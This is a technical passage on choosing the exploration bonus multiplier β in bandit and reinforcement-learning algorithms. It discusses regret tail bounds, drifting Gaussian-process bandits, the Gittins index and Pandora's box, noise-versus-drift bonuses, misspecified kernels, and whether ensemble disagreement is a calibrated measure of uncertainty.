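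Optimism fails at some point in the run with probability at most SAHK · exp(−2mK^α). In the example this is 0.4% for α = 0.25 and about 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ for α = 0.5. In exchange, the bound on expected regret is about nine times higher for α = 0.5. That bound is of order

H³SA(S + K^α) / gap

where the gap is the smallest difference in value between the best action and a worse one in any state. If no such gap exists, the result does not apply.

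Above the level of expected regret, the bound on the probability that regret exceeds x falls like exp(−x²/(H³K)), about as fast as for a normal distribution. Once x passes the order of H^(3/2) K^((1+α)/2), failures of optimism dominate the bound. It then stays at about exp(−K^α) however large x is if the agent uses K in its bonus, but keeps falling, like exp(−(x/H)^α), if the agent uses the current episode number. In that second case, the proof sets aside the first x/H episodes, which can add at most x to the regret. Regret well beyond x therefore requires further losses in later episodes, when the bonus is larger and optimism is less likely to fail.

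Khodadadian and Moharrami prove similar bounds for optimistic Q-learning. Their theorems show that a larger bonus is sufficient for a thinner tail, but not that it is necessary, and the constants are too large for choosing α in practice. With a gap of 0.1, the theorem's baseline for regret in the example stays above the largest possible loss until about 900 million episodes for α = 0.25, and 26 trillion for α = 0.5. The value of α also cannot be very large. At α = 1, the bound on expected regret grows in proportion to K, and the bonus never falls below (H − h − 1)√m because the agent can visit a pair at a given step at most K times.

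### A constant β in a changing environment

Lock-in is permanent only if the problem stays the same. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, study a function that drifts from round to round:

f_{t+1} = √(1 − ε) f_t + √ε g_{t+1}

Each g is a fresh draw from the GP prior, and ε is the drift rate. The agent knows ε and gives less weight to old observations accordingly.

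While the agent ignores an input, the input's posterior mean moves back toward 0 and its σ moves back toward the prior value. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and β = 2, an input with mean −1 and σ = 0.2 scores −0.6. If ε = 0.01, after 100 rounds without an observation its mean is −0.61 and its σ is 0.81, so it scores 1.0. The growing σ raises the input's score as a growing β would in a fixed problem, so β can stay constant here.

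In this setting, Mandl and Kekkonen prove a bound on expected regret with a constant β. In terms of the multiplier of σ, their condition is

β² ≥ 2(log(6/δ) + d log τ)

where d is the number of input dimensions and τ sets the fineness of a grid used in the proof. Neither the round number nor the length of the run appears. GP-UCB's original formula includes the round number because its δ covers the whole run, whereas this δ covers a single round.

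A 1% failure probability allows about 100 failures in a run of 10,000 rounds if it applies to each round, but if it applies to the whole run, 99 runs in 100 have no failure. A per-round guarantee is enough to bound expected regret, because expectations add even when failures in different rounds are related. If δ is the per-round failure probability, failures add at most about δ times the typical difference between the function's highest and lowest values to each round's expected regret, plus a logarithmic correction.

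Whether the function changes matters partly because it affects how these failures are distributed. In the Beta example at β = 2, about 4% of agents are wrong about B in any late round, and they are the same agents every time. Drift spreads the failures out, so each run has occasional bad stretches. Change also affects what a regret guarantee can promise. Any constant loss per round keeps average regret from reaching zero on a fixed function. When the function keeps changing, average regret generally cannot reach zero anyway, so the constant loss weakens the guarantee less. Mandl and Kekkonen accordingly do not claim that their result covers a fixed function.

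Their bound suggests a β² that rises with log(1/ε), so slower drift calls for a larger multiplier. When drift is slow, information stays useful for longer and σ is usually smaller. They tested this on a two-dimensional grid of 400 inputs, with 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. The last column below shows the results of their approximate formula for the squared exponential kernel used in the test.

| Drift rate ε | Rounds until the correlation halves | Best constant β in simulation | β suggested by the bound |
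|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 138 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 1,386 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

For 400 inputs, GP-UCB's original formula with δ = 0.05 gives a β of 7.5 in round 10,000. At all three drift rates, a wide range of constants also beat a tuned schedule, β² = 0.8 log(4t), under which β rises to 2.9 by the end. The data came from the model the agent assumed, with a known drift rate, so the test does not show how well a constant β works when the drift rate is misestimated.

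An operator who wants a guarantee for a single run needs a larger β. Mandl and Kekkonen show that with probability 1 − ω, the loss from failures is at most 1/ω times the bound on its expected value, so 99% confidence multiplies this part of the bound by 100. If the operator chooses ω before the run, β can account for it with a much smaller increase. With ε = 0.01 and two dimensions, cutting ω from 10% to 0.1% raises their recommended multiplier from 4.0 to 5.0, which still does not depend on the length of the run.

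Some decisions require intervals that hold in all rounds at once. An agent that stops as soon as its regret bound falls below a target uses the data to pick the stopping round, so it may pick a round in which the bound has failed. With a 1% chance of failure in each of 100 rounds, and independent failures, at least one bound fails in 63% of runs. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, therefore let the allowed failure probability in round t shrink like 1/t², but they use a narrower interval at the chosen input. They can do this because the chosen input is a single known point, while the interval at the unknown best input has to allow for every candidate. With 1,000 inputs, in round 100 and with δ = 0.05, the interval at the chosen input needs about 4.7 standard deviations instead of 6.3. The agent still uses the larger β to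 choose inputs, and only the stopping test becomes tighter.

### Average performance and rare failures

An agent can be right to drop a good arm, given what it has observed. After four straight failures, an agent with a uniform prior gives B a 3% chance of being better than A. Even if the agent learned B's true probability without pulling it again, being able to switch to B would add only 0.0026 per round to its expected reward. Another pull of B lowers expected reward by 0.33, and the agent cannot recover that loss unless at least 128 rounds remain afterwards. After k failures, the minimum is k · 2^(k+1) rounds, which is 4 for one failure, 16 for two and 768 for six. In this example, β = 1 suits an agent with a dozen rounds left and β = 2 suits one with a hundred, and neither value has to guarantee optimism.

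This reasoning favours a small β when runs are short or when the average over many runs is what matters. An online shop that runs thousands of brief tests can accept dropping the better advertisement in a few of them. The argument is weaker for a single long run, where no other runs offset a 4% chance of losing 0.1 in every round. The argument also relies on the prior. If most arms are better than the prior suggests, the agent wrongly drops arms more often than it calculates, and with a constant β it has no later chance to discover the mistake. Kolter and Ng's impossibility theorem describes a similar permanent loss for bonuses that shrink too fast.

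Experiments that favour a small β mostly measure average performance, and they often use too few runs to reveal rare failures. Many of the bonus-scale sweeps with neural networks used ten runs or fewer per setting. If 4.3% of runs fail permanently, ten runs have a 64% chance of including no failure, and it takes about 70 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At β = 3 in the Beta example, the same 95% chance requires more than 500 runs. A tuned β may therefore suit typical performance while its failure rate remains unknown.

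Protecting against early lock-in may not need a β as enormous as those in the MDP proofs. In the Beta example, raising β from 2 to 3 cuts the chance of early lock-in by a factor of about eight, but raises the number of pulls of a bad arm from 96 to 216. For a run of known length, a constant β chosen for an acceptable failure rate may be enough. If the run has no fixed end and the problem does not change, any constant β leaves some chance of permanent loss, and β has to keep growing to remove it.

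## Whether posterior variance is the right thing to reward

Raising β multiplies every bonus by the same factor, so it can't change which of two actions gets the larger bonus. Suppose two arms both have a posterior standard deviation of 2, but the noise variance is 9 for one and 900 for the other. Both arms get the same bonus at any β, but the agent learns much more from pulling the first. One more pull typically moves the posterior mean by 1.1 for the first arm and by 0.13 for the second.

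Posterior variance also doesn't measure whether what the agent learns would change its choice. To judge how much these omissions matter, we need a problem where the exact value of exploring is known.

### The Gittins index

For bandits with independent arms and discounted reward, the Gittins index gives that exact value. An arm's index is defined for an agent that has only that arm and can retire at any time on a fixed salary of λ per round. It is the salary at which pulling the arm and retiring are equally good. If arms change only when pulled, always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal.

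Take an arm that pays either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal probability. Its posterior mean is 0.5 and its σ is 0.5. One pull settles which kind of arm it is, and the agent retires if it pays 0. The break-even salary therefore satisfies

λ = ½ + ½γλ

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the Gittins index is 0.91, which is 0.82σ above the mean. With γ = 0.5, it is 0.67, or 0.33σ above the mean. If the rewards were too noisy for pulls to reveal anything, the index would equal the mean, 0.5, and the bonus would be zero. The β that reproduces the index can therefore be 0.82, 0.33 or 0 for the same σ.

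*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea with a problem called Pandora's box. An agent holds a prize worth 10 and may open two closed boxes at a cost of 1 each. Box 1 contains 14 with probability ½, and box 2 contains 18 with probability ⅕. Otherwise they are empty. The agent can keep only one prize. A box's index g is the value of a prize in hand at which opening the box breaks even. For box 1, ½(14 − g) = 1 gives g = 12, and for box 2, ⅕(18 − g) = 1 gives g = 13. The optimal policy opens box 2 first, and then box 1 only if box 2 is empty. Its expected payoff after costs is 11.4.

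A bonus rule would score each closed box at its mean plus βσ, minus its cost, which gives 6 + 7β for box 1 and 2.6 + 7.2β for box 2.

| β | What the agent does | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.57 | keeps the 10 | 10.0 |
| 0.57 to 1.03 | opens box 1, then stops | 11.0 |
| 1.03 to 1.58 | opens box 1, and box 2 only if box 1 is empty | 11.3 |
| 1.58 to 17 | opens box 1, then always box 2 | 11.2 |
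| above 17 | opens box 2, then always box 1 | 11.2 |

No value of β reaches 11.4. With β above 17, the agent opens the boxes in the right order, but even after finding 18, the agent pays to open a box that can't hold more than 14. The loss is small here. Looking one step ahead without β also gives 11.3, but Scully and Terenin cite versions of the problem where one-step lookahead falls short by an arbitrarily large amount.

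### Arms that differ in noise and drift

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) applies the index to arms whose true mean reward changes over time. In each round the mean moves by a random step of variance v, the volatility. A pull returns the current mean plus noise of variance s, the stochasticity. Both v and s widen the posterior. If P is the posterior variance after the last round, the usual bonus is β√(P + v), which does not contain s.

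The Gittins index for such an arm equals the posterior mean plus a bonus that depends on P, s, v and the discount factor. Piray proves that at a given P this bonus never rises with the noise s and never falls with the drift v. An agent with less noisy observations can add noise to them and then follow any rule available to an agent with noisier ones, so it must do at least as well. More drift makes the next posterior mean more variable, and the agent benefits from this because it can stay with the arm if that mean is high and retire if it is low. When Piray held P fixed and raised s from 10 to 1,000, the usual bonus stayed the same while the Gittins bonus fell.

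The index loses its guarantee if arms drift while the agent is not choosing them. For this case Piray derives an approximate bonus, CAUSE, which depends on v and s and has its own multiplier, fixed at ½. CAUSE performed about as well as the exact optimum in the two settings where Piray could compute that optimum: arms without drift and problems with only two arms.

The main experiment used four arms, 200 rounds, a discount factor of 0.95 and 1,000 runs. Every agent was given v and s. In the mixed setting, v was 1 or 4 and s was 9 or 25. In the noise setting, v was 4 for all arms, and s was 9 for two and 900 for the other two. In the drift setting, s was 25 for all arms and v was 1 or 100. The table gives discounted regret.

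| Method | Mixed | Noise varies | Drift varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| β = 0.5 | 44.4 | 78.6 | 118.8 |
| β = 1 | 41.4 | 82.2 | 104.7 |
| β = 2 | 47.4 | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| β = 3 | 59.5 | 119.8 | 182.0 |
| Gittins index | 42.6 | 74.1 | 125.0 |
| CAUSE | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

At β = 1, the usual bonus was statistically tied with CAUSE in the mixed and drift settings. In the noise setting, it did worse than CAUSE at every β and worse than no bonus at β = 2. CAUSE's performance also depended on its own multiplier, but ½ was best or tied for best in all three settings, while the best β varied by setting.

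The remaining gap in the noise setting is only about 6%, and the best β there was the lowest one tested, so a value between 0 and 0.5 might narrow it further. Tuning comes this close because noise has a second effect, which the theorem excludes by fixing P. The agent learns about a noisy arm slowly, so the arm's posterior stays wide. By Piray's formula, CAUSE's bonus in the first round is 3.0 for a quiet arm and 1.9 for a noisy one, while the usual bonus at β = 0.5 is 2.7 for both. If the agent pulls an arm in every round, CAUSE's bonus eventually settles at 1.1 for a quiet arm and 3.7 for a noisy one, and the usual bonus settles at 1.4 and 3.9. So a noisy arm should sometimes get the larger bonus, and the usual bonus is most misleading early on.

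The Gittins index, used here as the yardstick, assumes that arms don't change while they aren't being pulled. This assumption is wrong in the drift setting, and it made the index do worse than the usual bonus, a cruder quantity, with β tuned to 0.5 or 1.

Replacing variance with information is not enough either. Piray also tested information-directed sampling, which weighs an arm's expected regret against the information from one pull, ½ log(1 + (P + v)/s). This information falls as noise increases, but the method's regret in the noise setting was 87.5, again worse than with no bonus. With 16 arms, it tied for best. Ma and Lee's test of mutual information on LazyChain was similarly inconclusive.

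The case for rewarding information gain instead of variance is stronger when the agent cannot separate its ignorance from the noise. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if noise differs between states, the variance of a model's predictions mixes the two, while expected information gain still identifies the states the agent knows little about. But an agent usually has to estimate the noise as well. When Piray gave an agent a fixed estimate of the noise s, it attributed the extra variation to drift and explored the noisy arms 2.6 times as often as an agent that estimated both noise and drift.

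### When the kernel is wrong

So far this section has assumed that σ measures uncertainty correctly. With a Gaussian process, this is true only if the kernel is correct. σ does not depend on the observed rewards, so even very surprising rewards leave it unchanged unless the agent changes the kernel.

Suppose the true function comes from a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.25, but the agent assumes a length scale of 1. It observes the function at x = 0 without noise and predicts its value at x = 0.5. Under the agent's kernel the two values have a correlation of 0.88, so it computes σ = 0.47. Their true correlation is 0.14, and the agent's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1.24. The true value therefore falls within 2σ of the prediction 55% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The agent would need β = 5.3 to reach 95% at this point.

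The rewards contain evidence of the mistake, because values at these two inputs typically differ by 0.48 if the length scale is 1 and by 1.3 if it is 0.25. The most common practice is therefore to choose the length scale that makes the observed data most probable. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, warn that with few observations both short and long length scales can fit the data, so the chosen one may be too long and the intervals too narrow.

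Exploration makes this worse, because the agent chooses its own data. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) uses a function that is smooth on the right and has a narrow, higher peak on the left, at x = 0.3. An agent that starts with a few points from the smooth part fits a long length scale and is confident enough about the left side not to explore it. It keeps choosing x = 1, so it never collects the data that would correct the length scale. A fully Bayesian agent that averaged over length scales got stuck in the same place. Both agents also got stuck on two materials-design problems, where good configurations are rare.

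An earlier algorithm, A-GP-UCB, shortens the length scale indefinitely. Its assumptions eventually cover the true function, but then it explores far too much. Ziomek and colleagues keep the long length scales as candidates and gradually add shorter ones. In each round the agent uses the candidate with the smallest regret bound so far, so it rarely uses the short ones. If using a short one leads to much better values, the agent discards the long ones whose results are too much worse.

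A-GP-UCB's regret bound is larger than that of an agent that knows the best length scale by a factor of order gᵈ, where g is the factor by which the shortest length scale has shrunk and d is the number of input dimensions. For the new method, the bound is larger by a factor of order d ln g. With d = 2 and g = 100, gᵈ is 10,000 and d ln g is about 9. The new method found good solutions on all four test problems, but it assumes that the noise level is known and that the length scale is the same in every direction.

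Another option is to enlarge β until the interval covers every plausible length scale. Capone and colleagues take σ from the shortest plausible length scale and use the multiplier

√(Π ℓ_max/ℓ_min) · (β + 2‖y‖/s)

where the product runs over the input dimensions, ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of observed rewards, and s is here the standard deviation of the noise. The first factor allows for the uncertainty about σ, and the last term for the change in the posterior mean when the length scale changes. With two dimensions and length scales between 0.5 and 2, the first factor is 4, which turns a β of 6.3 into 25. The last term can be much worse. With 100 rewards of typical size 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it is 200, and the multiplier becomes 825. Capone and colleagues suggest a smaller term when the posterior means under different length scales turn out to be close.

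Even this fails if no length scale fits. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, let the true function differ by up to ε from the nearest function the kernel can represent. For inputs sampled at random, their bound on the prediction error has a term for noise and a term for the function's complexity, both multiplied by σ. A third term, for the wrong kernel, is a multiple of ε alone. It stays the same as data accumulate and σ shrinks, so β would have to grow like 1/σ to cover it. If that term is 0.05, covering it adds 0.5 to β when σ is 0.1 and 5 when σ is 0.01.

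The remaining option is to limit the damage. The earlier regret bound for such problems contains a loss of order ε√γ_n per round, where γ_n is the information gain. Maran and Szepesvári reduce this to order ε, up to logarithms, for kernels that meet certain conditions. Their algorithm splits the inputs into regions and fits each one separately, with a different bonus. With ε = 0.01 and γ_n = 100, the loss falls from about 0.1 per round to 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Sampling from the posterior does not protect against a wrong kernel either. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) notes that algorithms with optimal regret under a correct prior may do poorly when the prior is even mildly wrong.

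### Ensembles as estimates of uncertainty

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tests ensemble disagreement, the usual substitute for σ in neural networks, on a published model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The model's designers subtract the disagreement among five predictors from the reward to keep the robot away from situations where the model is unreliable. An exploration bonus would add the disagreement instead, but both uses need it to measure the model's uncertainty.

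The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 predicted steps, but it was much too small. A one-σ interval should contain the true value 68% of the time, but at 100 steps it did so 4.6% of the time. If the errors were normal, σ would be about 17 times too small.

Singh identifies three causes of the ensemble's low coverage. The ensemble is overconfident even one step ahead. Its members share most of their network, so errors in the shared part don't show up as differences between their predictions. After each step, every member continues from the ensemble's average prediction, which keeps their errors from accumulating separately. Letting each member continue from its own prediction raised coverage to 33%.

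A larger β can compensate for a σ that is always too small by the same factor, but here the factor depends on how far ahead the model predicts. Singh fitted a separate correction for each prediction horizon, which restored the coverage of one-σ intervals but not of two-σ intervals. Singh studied only one robot, one gait and one dataset, and did not train a policy, so it is unknown how much the error would reduce reward.

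Theory gives a similarly mixed answer. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study models with more random features than data points, a simplified stand-in for large neural networks. They prove that the variance across such an ensemble measures how much the prediction would change if the model were infinitely wide. In one special case, where the features are Gaussian, this is proportional to a true posterior variance:

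ensemble variance = GP posterior variance × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

Here ‖h‖ is the norm of the fitted function, D is the number of features and N is the number of data points. A suitable β can then correct the bonus, but the right value of β depends on the architecture. With 6 data points, going from 200 features to 400 shrinks the ensemble's σ by a factor of 1.4, so β has to rise by 43% although the agent's knowledge is the same. With ReLU features, which are closer to those of real networks, the ratio between the two variances varied across inputs, so no single β can correct the bonus.

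The scale of the initial weights matters too. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), when the data do not fully determine the predictor, the ensemble members disagree because of noise left over from their random starting weights. If α is the scale of that noise and τ is the standard deviation of the prior, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. For α = 0.1 and τ = 1, σ is ten times too small, and multiplying β by ten corrects it. When training does determine the predictor, the disagreement falls to almost zero, so a larger β adds little to the bonus.

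Experiments have not established how serious this is in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, and that this appears to be the larger part of the total. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that estimates from ensembles and other deep-learning methods sometimes fail to shrink as the training set grows. This second fault is more damaging for a bonus, because if σ doesn't fall with data, the bonus keeps rewarding exploration.

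### What a larger β can cover

The case for posterior variance is mostly practical. A Gaussian process gives σ in one formula, whereas Piray had to solve a planning problem repeatedly, with a different salary each time, to find the Gittins bonus. Scully and Terenin acknowledge that the Gittins index is exactly optimal only for a limited set of problems, although it often works well outside them. Proofs can also use the way variances add up, as the regret bounds for GP-UCB do, including Iwazaki's recent improvement. Piray notes that regret bounds for index rules like CAUSE are still an open problem when arms drift on their own.

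Variance also ranks options correctly when all arms have the same noise and the same drift. The arm with the widest posterior is then also the one the agent learns most from pulling, and it has the largest Gittins bonus. The failures in Piray's noise setting required noise variances that differed by a factor of 100. In the mixed setting, where they differed by less than a factor of three, a tuned β was good enough.

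A larger β also compensates for moderate errors in σ, without causing excess exploration if the errors are uniform. If σ is too small only in some places, a β large enough for the worst of them makes the agent explore too much elsewhere. The number of pulls of a worse arm grows roughly with β², so raising β from 2 to 5.3 in the length-scale example would lead to about seven times as many pulls of worse arms wherever σ was already accurate.

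*JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating classifiers, gives a reason to expect a large multiplier to do less harm with ensembles. In its example, the ensemble members agree closely where data are plentiful and disagree more, but still too little, where data are scarce. Multiplying the disagreement by a large factor corrects it where data are scarce and barely changes it where they are plentiful, because there is little disagreement there to multiply. But choosing that factor requires data on the size of the actual errors, which an exploring agent lacks for places it has not visited.
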